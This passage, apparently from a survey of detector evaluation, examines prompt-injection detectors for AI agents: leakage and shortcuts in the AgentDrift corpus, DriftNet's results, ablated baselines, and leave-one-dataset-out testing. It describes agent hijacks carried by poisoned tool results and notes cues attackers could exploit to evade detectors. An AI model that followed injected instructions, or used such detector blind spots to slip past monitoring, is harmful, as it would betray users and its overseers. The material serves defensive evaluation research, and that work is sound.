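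Gains of this size are about what memorisation would produce. If a model gets every leaked case right and does no better on the rest, its score rises by roughly the leaked share times the gap between its original score and a perfect one. A 20% leak would add about 0.1 to a score of 0.5 but only 0.01 to a score of 0.95, so it would be hard to notice in an easy corpus.

Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They count 47 (65%) as affected by data leakage, though they give the share as 57% elsewhere. In 27 of the 47, they judged leakage only likely, for instance because the test data had been public before the model's training data was collected. Such suspicions can be wrong. When they gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from one of the vulnerability datasets, which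 draws on well-known public projects, no model completed any of them correctly.

Of the 7,036 poisoned tool results in AgentDrift, 99.7% are unique strings, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain found the same four words from a target domain, "compliance review ext audit", in 25% of them. No other target domain appears in as many as 2%. About three-quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000, and similar shares mention a transfer or an audit address at the user's own company. The example of Leila Hassan and her email thread has all three. A detector could therefore learn to treat $5,000 as a sign that a run is harmless, which would lower its false-positive rate on this corpus but make it easier for attackers to evade elsewhere.

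Pinjari and Saint-Germain trace these phrases partly to their own prompts. The prompt for each category of run included one worked example, and the generator kept reusing parts of it. Nearly all of the 250 tasks occur in every category, so knowing the task gives a detector little help in predicting the label. But the default split puts the same tasks in training and test, so it can't measure how well a detector would do on new tasks.

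### The fictional user's identity

AgentDrift's most serious leak came from a scheduling accident. Pinjari and Saint-Germain call each run's fictional user, employer and contacts its "world". They planned to use 50 worlds in each of the five domains, or 250 in all, but the corpus contains 1,141.

The runs came from 30 jobs on a computing cluster, one for each combination of domain and kind of run. The first job to need a domain's worlds was supposed to create them and save them for the domain's other jobs. But the cluster started a domain's six jobs at the same time, and any job that found no saved worlds created 50 of its own. Only the email jobs started late enough to find a saved set, and they share 47 worlds. The other domains have 271 to 293 worlds each, most of which occur in only one kind of run.

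In those four domains, a detector can learn which fictional people get attacked. In the loan case, it sees the customer's name in the agent's first call, which looks up the credit score of "rohan_mehta_123". If Rohan Mehta appeared in training only in hijacked runs, a detector could flag this run from its first line, before the attack arrives.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured the leak with a predictor that contains no model. For each test run, it finds the training runs with the same world and predicts their most common category, or "benign" if there are none. It separates attacked runs from the rest with 86.1% accuracy, whereas always predicting "not attacked" would give 55.8%. Its accuracy is between 93.3% and 98.2% in the four affected domains but 47.7% in email, which is worse than always predicting "not attacked". This is probably because attacked runs are the largest category in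 email, at 46%, so the predictor predicts "attacked" for most of the shared worlds.

### Position, length and style

Attacks in AgentDrift also arrive at predictable moments. About 98% of the poisoned results come at step 2 or 3, mostly at step 3 in full hijacks and at step 2 in everything else. Poisoned results are also longer than other tool results, averaging 189 characters against 88 for the corpus as a whole, because they contain both the expected content and the attacker's instruction. Real attackers have to add text too, so the difference in length isn't purely an accident of this corpus. But real tool results vary far more in length, and a long email usually contains no attack.

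The last route is the generator's style. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that a detector could learn how Llama-3.3-70B writes. They consider the risk limited because the same model wrote both the attacked and the harmless runs, but its instructions differed between kinds of run. The refusals in resisted attacks, for example, are 54 words long, while the corpus's average thought is 79 characters, or perhaps 13 words. A detector could probably find most resisted attacks by looking for an unusually long thought.

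Style can leak the label more directly when the two classes come from different places. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, GPT-4o-mini wrote every benign prompt by paraphrasing one from a public dataset or a template. The injections come from three other datasets and a set of templates. Unless GPT-4o-mini also paraphrased the injections, a classifier could score well by recognising the model's prose. Removing near-duplicates, as the benchmark does, would not prevent this.

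### What the surface baseline rules out

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested whether crude features are enough to solve AgentDrift. They fitted a logistic regression to six features of each run: the number of steps, the number of outside recipients in the agent's calls, whether there was any outside recipient, whether there was any outside web address, the number of calls to tools with names such as "send" or "delete", and the number of terms from a list of 26 suspicious keywords. This baseline had a precision of 0.778, a recall of 0.554 and an F1 of 0.647.

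The baseline's recall depended heavily on the kind of attack. It caught 88.0% of full hijacks, which often send something outside, but only 8.2% of partial hijacks and 23.1% of delayed executions, which mix one or two bad steps with ordinary ones. It also flagged 18.7% of resisted attacks, compared with 10.5% of benign runs.

These results do rule out simple word-spotting. At least one suspicious keyword appears in 97.3% of hard negatives and 94.7% of resisted attacks, but in only 71.0% of successful attacks. A fifth of the successful attacks contain no suspicious keyword, outside recipient or outside web address.

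Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that nearly half of the attacks "require modeling the behavioral sequence". This doesn't follow, because the six numbers in their baseline leave out the strongest shortcuts in the corpus. They contain no information about names, the order of steps, the length of the tool results or the string ext-audit.com. The baseline's counts give an accuracy of 73.3%, while the world lookup reaches 86.1% on the same test runs, also without modelling any behaviour. A weak baseline shows only that its features are weak, so a tester who wants to show that a corpus has no easy solution has to try the features most likely to provide one.

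### DriftNet

Pinjari and Saint-Germain then trained a detector on AgentDrift. *DriftNet* describes how the detector turns each step into a two-part vector. A frozen (not retrained) sentence encoder converts the step's tool name, thought, arguments and result into 768 numbers. Four more numbers record whether the agent's call contains email or web addresses from outside the user's world. A small transformer with under two million trainable parameters takes the whole sequence of vectors, along with each step's position, and outputs a verdict on the run and one of the four labels for each step.

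DriftNet's training and test sets share no tasks. Its settings were chosen from 20 random configurations using validation data, and the test was then run once. On 1,722 test runs, DriftNet had a precision of 0.982, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.983. The surface baseline, retrained on the same split, had an F1 of 0.678. DriftNet caught 98.6% of partial hijacks and 93.2% of delayed executions, and flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks.

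Separating the tasks was a sensible precaution, but it left the leak through the worlds as large as before. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain repeated the lookup on the new split, it reached 86.9% against a majority rate of 55.0%. The four address features don't reveal which world a run belongs to, but the sentence encoder processes names, companies and addresses wherever they occur in a step. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore concede that identity might account for part of the score for whole runs.

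The DriftNet paper argues that a user's identity can't account for the step-level results, because it is the same at every step of a run and so can't single out any one step. DriftNet marked exactly the right injection step in 98.7% of attacked runs. For the hijacked steps, the mean overlap |Ĥ ∩ H| / |Ĥ ∪ H| was 0.979, where H is the set of steps labelled hijacked and Ĥ is the set that DriftNet marked.

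Identity alone can't, but it can do so indirectly. In the four affected domains, most worlds belong to one kind of run, and the kind of run nearly determines where the attack arrives. A detector could go from the user's name to the kind of attack, and from there to the usual step. AgentDrift's published counts show how far this would get it:

| Kind of attack | Usual injection step | Attacks with the injection at that step | Exact matches by DriftNet |
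|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 3 | 2,850 of 3,136 (90.9%) | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 2 | 1,497 of 1,500 (99.8%) | 98.6% |
| Delayed execution | 2 | 900 of 900 (100%) | 94.9% |
| All | | 5,247 of 5,536 (94.8%) | 98.7% |

Guessing the injection step from the kind of attack alone, without reading the run, would be right in 94.8% of cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DriftNet, which has to infer the kind of attack. Without knowing the kind, always guessing step 3 would be right only about half the time. These guessing rates also cover the whole corpus, while DriftNet's results come from 775 test attacks. Still, guessing from the kind of attack does slightly better than DriftNet on partial hijacks and delayed executions, so DriftNet's success at finding the injection in those runs is no evidence that it recognises injected text.

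The full hijacks are better evidence. About 9% of them have the injection at an unusual step, which would be around 41 of the 450 in the test set if the test set resembles the rest of the corpus. DriftNet missed only one injection in the 450, so it must have found nearly all of the unusual ones from something in the steps themselves. That could be the attacker's instruction, but it could also be the length of the result or a stock phrase such as ext-audit.com.

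Hijacked steps are easier to identify by position in some runs than in others. In a full hijack, every step after the injection is hijacked, so locating the injection is enough to identify them all. In a partial hijack, guessing that only the step after the injection is hijacked would be exactly right in about 82% of cases and give a mean overlap of about 0.91, compared with DriftNet's 0.964. In a delayed execution, the single hijacked step follows the injection after one or more harmless steps, with no fixed number. DriftNet's overlap of 0.936 on these runs is probably the best evidence that it uses the agent's behaviour rather than position alone, though there are only 117 of them.

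Pinjari and Saint-Germain also point out that DriftNet raised fewer false alarms on resisted attacks and hard negatives than the lookup's accuracy would allow. But the lookup's overall accuracy includes email, where it fails. In the other four domains it is wrong in only 2% to 7% of cases, and a modest additional cue could close that gap. For resisted attacks, the long refusals would be a sufficient cue.

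### Email as a natural control

The scheduling accident also made the email jobs a control group. These jobs shared their worlds, so a user's name in them is a weak predictor of the label. If DriftNet relied on user identity, it should do worse on email than elsewhere.

| Domain | Distinct worlds | Accuracy of the world lookup | F1 of DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 47 | 47.7% | 0.990 |
| Banking | 287 | 96.9% | 0.973 |
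| Web | 271 | 93.3% | 0.981 |
| Coding | 271 | 96.2% | 0.971 |
| Medical | 293 | 98.2% | 1.000 |

DriftNet does better in email than in three of the other four domains, with two missed attacks and one false alarm in 343 runs. The lookup figures come from the default split and DriftNet's from the split that separates tasks, but in both splits all kinds of run share the email worlds. DriftNet can therefore tell attacked email runs from the rest without relying on identity.

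This doesn't prove that DriftNet ignores identity in the other domains. Email may also be easier for unrelated reasons. Email agents can forward messages to outsiders, which the address features capture directly. Banking agents have no tool for sending messages, and banking has few full hijacks. The results by domain cover only the verdict on the run, so they don't show whether DriftNet locates attacks equally well in email.

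As in the rest of the corpus, email attacks arrive at the same early steps, and resisted attacks come with the same long refusals from the same generator. An F1 of 0.990 on email is therefore good evidence against one shortcut but not against the others.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 12 attacks that DriftNet missed and found that in nine of them the result labelled as the injection contains no legible instruction. They reasonably attribute these misses partly to bad data. It would be useful to read the successes too, because if DriftNet also marked the labelled step in runs where that step's result contains no instruction, it must have used some other cue to find it.

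### Baselines that can't see the attack

The world lookup is an input-ablated baseline, a simple predictor that receives only the parts of the input that shouldn't matter. If such a baseline scores nearly as well as the detector, the test can't show that the detector recognises attacks.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath tested for shortcuts in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents do banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. Researchers commonly test a probe on how well it distinguishes the moment just after an agent reads an injection from other moments in the same attacked runs. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three the lengths of texts. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model or the words. The probes reached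 0.97 to 1.00 in applications they had been trained on.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found a more extreme case with an agent that operates websites. When they planted injections in the page's underlying text or in tool results, a baseline using four numbers scored 1.000, while the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771. One of the four numbers was the difference in length between a prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attacked one. An operator couldn't compute this difference on live traffic, where prompts have no clean version. The baseline's score shows that the pairing reveals the label, so it isn't evidence that a length check would work in practice.

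A strong ablated baseline doesn't prove that the detector uses the same cue. Testing this requires pairs that differ only in the attack. Kale and Vishwanath compared each attacked moment with its clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the injection. The seven numbers then scored only 0.65 to 0.75. The standard probes fell only to a median of 0.87, so they had learned something about the injection. But at their default threshold they flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of harmless notices formatted like the attack.

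Adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced these false alarms to 17% and 11%, and raised the AUROC against the twins to 0.98. The usual test would not have shown this improvement, because both sets of probes scored nearly 1.00 on it. The twins removed most of the reliance on position, and the look-alikes removed most of the reliance on formatting. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions helped much less than adding twins.

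Li and colleagues tried a similar comparison with attacks that appeared as a banner on the agent's screen. Their probe separated attacked screens from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998, and did just as well when they replaced the banner's text with gibberish of the same length. Its AUC for ranking real attacks above gibberish was 0.489, about chance, though with only 20 test trajectories the 95% interval runs from 0.327 to 0.647. It partly distinguished attacks from harmless commands (0.718), so it may have picked up some meaning. Li and colleagues conclude that such a result supports the claim that a probe separates clean screens from this attack, but not that it detects malicious content.

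The same problem affects detectors of vulnerable code. Evertz and colleagues cite work in which language models reached top benchmark scores but couldn't distinguish vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

### Masking and splitting

Masking removes a suspected shortcut from the text. For AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend hiding the recurring domains and dollar amounts, and replacing names and addresses with placeholders that preserve their relation to the user. In the loan case, Rohan Mehta would become "the user" and the address at usbank-external.com would become "an outside address". The masked text would still show that the agent had registered an outsider as a beneficiary, but it would not identify the user.

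Masking only at test time can give misleading results, because a detector may perform poorly on placeholders it has never seen. Retraining on masked text avoids this. Masking can also remove real evidence, such as the resemblance between usbank-external.com and the bank's own domain. The attacker chose the name for that resemblance, which a careful reader would find suspicious.

AgentDojo has a similar weakness. It reuses one attacker account in each application, such as a single bank account for all banking attacks. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on two applications and tested them on the other two, which use different attacker accounts. The AUROC against clean twins fell from 0.98 to 0.92. Some of that drop may come from the accounts, but the tools and tasks were also new, and they did not test fresh accounts on their own.

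Splitting the corpus controls what the detector has seen without changing the text. A split by task shows whether the detector can handle new requests, and a split by world prevents it from recognising users. Each split removes only one shortcut, so the lookup still reached 86.9% on the task-disjoint data. Neither split would remove the cues from the steps where injections usually occur or from the string ext-audit.com, because both recur across tasks and worlds. To remove the positional cue, testers would have to generate new runs with the injection at random steps, or add clean runs that match the attacked ones step for step. Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan to randomise the injection step and to use the same worlds for every kind of run. They have not yet published DriftNet's results with anonymised names or unseen worlds.

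A split by generator would train the detector on runs written by one model and test it on runs written by another. AgentDrift can't support this because one model wrote all of it. Adding a second model would make the detector less likely to rely on one model's style, but the prompts would have to change too, because the recurring phrases came partly from their worked examples. Another model given the same examples might well produce ext-audit.com again.

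## Training on some datasets and testing on another

A tester can train a detector on attack datasets published by some teams and test it on another team's. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) catalogues twenty public datasets of prompt injections, and others cover jailbreaks and harmful requests. Most of these datasets contain prompts rather than agent trajectories, so the results apply directly to input classifiers and probes but only indirectly to detectors that read whole runs.

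### Leaving out a whole dataset

Testers who pool several datasets usually shuffle the prompts and use cross-validation. They divide the pool into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test, so each dataset supplies both training and test prompts. In leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), the tester instead holds out one whole dataset, trains a detector on the others, scores it on the held-out dataset, and repeats this for every dataset. Researchers in other areas of machine learning already used LODO. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied it to malicious prompts and measured how much cross-validation had overstated the results.

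Fomin pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and indirect injections from BIPIA, InjecAgent and LLMail. LLMail contains emails that contestants wrote to hijack an email assistant in the competition described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025). The benign prompts include Enron business emails and several sets of ordinary instructions. Two of the password datasets share a system prompt, so Fomin merged them for leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, which leaves 17 datasets.

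Every LLMail prompt in this pool is an attack, and all of them have the same layout, with "Subject" before the subject line and "Body" before the text. If the Enron emails have a different layout, a classifier can learn that the LLMail layout means an attack. After a random split, this rule also works on the test data, which contains a fifth of the LLMail prompts. If the tester leaves LLMail out of training, the classifier can't learn the rule and must detect the attacks some other way.

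Such rules could account for most of a high score. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts. Given the published sizes and attack shares, a predictor that used only a prompt's source dataset, not its text, would classify about 90% of the prompts correctly. Ranking prompts by their dataset's share of attacks would give an AUC of about 0.97. This predictor is equivalent to the world lookup on AgentDrift.

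A probe can detect which dataset an example came from without being given the dataset's name. Fomin trained a logistic regression to identify the dataset from a model's activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time, or 96.6% with a decomposed version of the activations. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

### How far the scores fall

The study's main detectors are probes that read a model's activations at the end of the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO, a gap of 8.4 points. The gap was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B, though the rounded AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B (0.998 and 0.829) differ by 16.9. All four models exceeded 0.99 under cross-validation, so those results did not reveal that the Qwen probes would do so much worse than the others under LODO.

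Six of the datasets have official test splits, which allow a comparison by dataset for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy under LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half benign | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% benign | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
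| Enron | Business emails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions, 63% benign | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 70% benign | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's test split has only 116 prompts, too few to establish a gap of 2.5 points. The large gaps are well outside this noise. Accuracy on Enron is the share of emails that the probe let through, so the probe's false-positive rate there rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. At that rate, a company whose agent reads email would get false alarms on more than one in six legitimate messages. The rate probably rose because, without Enron, nearly all the emails in the training data contain attacks.

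InjecAgent, the dataset closest to real agent work, gave the least stable results. Probes trained without it caught 98.9% of its attacks when they used Llama-3.1-8B and none when they used Qwen-3.5-2B. With Llama-3.3-70B, recall was 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at another. Even the 98.9% may not show that the probes can tell attacks from benign tool use, because the pool has no benign dataset of tool calls. A probe that flagged every unfamiliar tool conversation as an attack would score 100%, and its false alarms would not be measured.

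Fomin tested whether single-class datasets or duplicate prompts explain the headline gap. On five datasets that mix attacks and benign prompts, accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on average. About 10.5% of the prompts have an exact copy in another dataset, and all of these are benign. They probably inflate leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) accuracy, because the copy stays in the training data.

A third, stronger objection is that the LODO figure pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, so it compares an attack scored by one probe with benign prompts scored by others. If one probe gives higher scores overall, the pooled AUC falls even if that probe ranks its own test prompts correctly. The probes seem to differ in this way, since the best threshold ranges from 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 for Jayavibhav. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore reflect shifting thresholds instead of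 a failure to recognise attacks, though such shifts would still cause an operator trouble. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the Gate AI evaluation, which tests for this problem by fixing one threshold at a low false-positive rate and checking whether it still works on each omitted dataset.

LODO detection rates also fall sharply when the false-positive rate (FPR) is kept low. The Llama-3.1-8B probes caught 60.4% of indirect injections outside InjecAgent at an FPR of 3.0%, but only 20.5% at 0.4%. Even at 0.4%, most alerts would be false if one case in 1,000 were an attack.

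Fomin works at Zenity, a security company that could benefit if buyers lost confidence in public benchmarks. However, the main results count against Fomin's own probes, and the code is public, so others can repeat the test.

### Coefficient retention

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out which features depended on a particular dataset. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as role-play or email formatting. A logistic regression gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature counts as evidence of an attack.

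If w is a feature's weight with all the data in training, and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, then the feature's coefficient retention is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

r = minᵢ (w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w)

A value near 1 means that no single dataset was essential to the feature's weight. A value near zero means that the weight almost disappears without one of the datasets, and a negative value means that the feature becomes evidence for the opposite class. The following example uses invented weights and three datasets:

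| Feature | Weight with all data | Without LLMail | Without Enron | Without Mosscap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Subject-and-body layout | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Request for a password | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama share would fall to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rise to 56% with one of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active much more often on attacks than on benign prompts, so simply comparing the two classes would not have exposed them as shortcuts.

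A weakness of the measure is that retention can be low even for a real sign of an attack. The request for a password in the last row of the example has low retention because Mosscap is the only dataset in the pool with password attacks. Mosscap also contributed more shortcuts than the other datasets that Fomin lists, but some of these may therefore be features that a good detector should use.

Fomin also removed the 14 shortcuts, and the average LODO AUC over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A cue as broad as the layout of an email probably affects many of the 131,072 features, so deleting 14 wouldn't remove it.

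### Seven remedies

Fomin then tried to close the gap with seven changes to training, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B:

| Remedy | Change in the overall LODO result (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise representations that reveal the dataset (adversarial training) | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
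| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to recovering 8 points. Adversarial training was also unstable, and Fomin allows that better settings might exist.

Removing the 16 directions is the most informative of the failures. It reduced performance by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions reduced it by only 0.02, so the loss came from what these particular directions contain. The effect varied widely by dataset, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin infers that information about a prompt's dataset partly overlaps with information about whether it is malicious.

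This overlap is hard to avoid when every tool conversation in the pool is an attack. Reweighting the same prompts can't change that, but adding benign tool conversations might help, as clean twins and harmless look-alikes helped Kale and Vishwanath's probes.

### Narrower training data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much larger drops with much less varied training data. Their probes detect harmful requests, not injections. They used seven models and trained each probe on one benign dataset, Alpaca, and one malicious dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy on fresh prompts from the same two datasets was at least 98.8%. The probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench, neither of which was used in training. They correctly let through 79% to 95% of the prompts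 in Dolly, a benign dataset also not used in training.

A probe that misses nearly every new attack but passes most benign prompts has probably learned something about how prompts are phrased. It could separate Alpaca's instructions from the questions in ForbiddenQuestions by treating questions as harmful. It would then pass AdvBench's requests, many of which are phrased as instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the probes relied on sentence form by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these sentences as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the sentences into a different form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also reacted to vocabulary, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of benign questions that contained alarming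 words, such as how to kill a Python process. As with the simple baselines on AgentDojo, a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, usually exceeding 95% accuracy.

The models themselves did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether prompts from the same benign and malicious datasets were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. So the probes failed because of what they had learned from two datasets, and their failure doesn't show that the models lacked the relevant information.

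Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench and HarmBench, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much broader training helps. Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. Fomin's probes, trained on 16 datasets, caught 90.8% and 42.8%. But the probe Fomin tested on AdvBench had trained on HarmBench, and vice versa. When Fomin left both datasets out of training, combined accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

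For indirect injections, related datasets were much less useful. Leaving BIPIA, InjecAgent and LLMail out of training together, instead of one at a time, lowered accuracy on them only from 62.3% to 61.6%, and accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points. Training on the other two datasets apparently did not help the probe with LLMail. For a developer protecting an agent, this is more discouraging than the average gap, because it suggests that collecting more public injection datasets may not help much with a new one.

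### Changes in ranking and in the kind of error

The large drops are not peculiar to probes. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several kinds of text classifier on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset. They then tested them on three combinations of unseen datasets, each half attacks and half benign. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign prompts:

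| Detector | Same datasets | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and hard negatives | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase frequencies | 0.595 | 0.496 | **0.808** | 0.673 |
| Sentence meaning plus hand-written rules | 0.843 | 0.726 | 0.645 | **0.730** |
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | **0.954** | 0.748 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 0.935 | **0.753** | 0.731 | 0.637 |

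Word frequencies did best on the test with hard negatives, but a developer who chose by the first column would reject them and pick RoBERTa. The hard negatives come from NotInject, a set of benign prompts with words typical of attacks, so a word-based detector might be expected to fail on them. Akinrele and Gowda attribute the success of word frequencies to wording peculiar to the datasets. When they added features for explicit attack phrases, the score dropped from 0.808 to 0.621, presumably because NotInject's prompts contain such phrases.

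At an FPR of 1%, DeBERTa's recall was 74% on its own datasets, 34% on HarmBench and Alpaca, 35% on the hard negatives and 10% on Qualifire. These figures are optimistic because Akinrele and Gowda took them from the test data's own ROC curve. But the training set was very small, and a larger one might have reduced the drop. On Qualifire, the best of these detectors classified 73% of prompts correctly, while Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, reached 78% on a less balanced sample.

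Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, found a smaller decline. They compared 15 defences against jailbreaks and other malicious prompts. They trained four of these on 18 datasets and kept another nine for testing only, after removing duplicates within and across datasets. On those nine, DeBERTa's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.976, and the AUC of a random forest based on single words fell from 0.990 to 0.951.

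On the unseen data, the random forest's recall fell from 0.618 to 0.396, while its precision stayed near 0.99. DeBERTa lost mostly precision, which dropped from 0.978 to 0.533, while its recall fell from 0.963 to 0.910. Much of that drop in precision occurred because attacks made up only 3.5% of the unseen data, compared with 16% of the familiar test data. The published figures imply that DeBERTa's false-positive rate also rose, from about 0.4% to 2.9%. If attacks had made up 16% of both test sets, that increase would have lowered its precision to about 0.86.

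The decline may also be smaller because the new attacks resembled those in the training data. The unseen data contain only 376 malicious prompts, some from public jailbreak collections, and the training data included another such collection. Zizzo and colleagues suggest two explanations for how well the small classifiers did against much larger models. Either the public datasets represent the variety of attacks well enough and small classifiers are competitive, or the datasets are too narrow to show the advantage of a more capable defence. Fomin's results support the second explanation, since a more varied selection of datasets produced larger failures.

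### Tests that find almost no gap

Some detectors do nearly as well on unseen data, but the kind of data held out of training differs between studies. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) had a mean recall of 99.98% on attack families absent from its training data, with no false positives. The benign test prompts were also new, but they came from the same pool as the benign training prompts. A detector that had learned to recognise this pool could get the same result by flagging everything else.

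*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a test of the opposite kind. Its detector was trained to find trigger-based injections in Enron emails and achieved an AUC of at least 0.9996 on other kinds of document. The test cut every document to 100 words, and the threshold needed adjusting for full-length documents. The training attacks came from a fixed pool of components, so testing on new documents alone doesn't show whether the detector would recognise attacks written by someone else. A separate test in the paper covers unseen attacks.

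*AlignSentinel* (2026) comes closer to LODO by training detectors on its own benchmark and testing them on an external one, IHEval, where it reports strong transfer. This is evidence that a gap isn't inevitable, but one external benchmark is a small sample when a single probe's results can range from 43% to 99% across datasets.

A detector can still be overrated when its performance gap under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing is small. Fomin warns that datasets built by similar methods will make a detector look better than it is. LODO also uses fixed attacks, so it doesn't test the detector against an attacker who adapts to it.

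### Disagreement about what counts as an attack

Datasets may differ in how they define an attack as well as in style. If two teams use different definitions, a detector that has correctly learned one team's definition will score lower on the other team's test. Part of the gap would then come from disagreement about labels.

Datasets differ in what they count as malicious. AdvBench includes plain requests for illegal help, even though they involve no injection. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) describes JailbreakDB, a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts with a column that separates raw harmful requests from those that use a technique such as role-play or encoding, so users can choose a broad or a narrow definition. The annotations in *LLMail-Inject* likewise label whether a submission is a valid attempt at an attack. Counting only successful attacks would be far stricter,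 since *SoK: PIAtlas* reports that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this competition and another achieved their objective.

Sometimes a single text has no obvious label. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) discusses StepJack, a benchmark whose attacks are spread over several pieces of content that only work together. One team might label each piece as malicious, while another might label only the combination as malicious.

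Two commercial-style guards in Fomin's comparison show how much the definition of an attack can matter. ProtectAI's detector, built for prompt injection, flagged none of the plain harmful requests. Llama Guard, built by Meta to moderate conversations, flagged 97.4% of them but only 27.4% of indirect injections outside InjecAgent. Neither low score is a fault if the guard was not meant to catch that category. ProtectAI's 8.0% recall on indirect injections is harder to excuse, because they count as attacks under its own definition.

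Disagreement about labels can't explain the false alarms, however. No team would call an ordinary Enron email an attack, yet the share that Fomin's probe flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A question about making bread isn't malicious under any definition, but Wang and colleagues' probes flagged most such sentences. Disagreement about labels is a more plausible explanation for Jayavibhav, which has the largest gap. Its best threshold was unusually high, which could mean that some prompts labelled benign in the dataset are ones other teams would call attacks, but the probe could also have scored its prompts too high because of their style.

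To separate the two explanations, testers could have annotators relabel a sample from every dataset using one written definition, without seeing the original labels, and then score the detectors again. Any remaining gap would be due to something other than the definition. None of these four studies did this, so the share of the gap that comes from labels is unknown. Developers need to know the cause because they should respond to mismatched definitions by choosing one and relabelling the training data, but a shortcut requires new examples in which it fails.

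LODO also requires retraining the detector for every dataset, which a customer who bought a finished product can't do. Liu instead directly measures how much the training data of published detectors overlap with the test data, without retraining the detectors.

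## Published detectors re-tested on agent benchmarks, unseen tools and rare attacks

Customers who download a finished detector have little besides its benchmark scores to judge it by. Liu tested whether those scores predict how well a detector screens the text that an agent's tools return. The test covered fifteen detectors from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, released between 2023 and 2026 and ranging from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. One was PIGuard, which a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai had judged effective against indirect injection on the basis of BIPIA. Liu also tested two general language models as judges, giving each the user's request and one tool output and asking whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for.

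### Replaying an agent's tool calls

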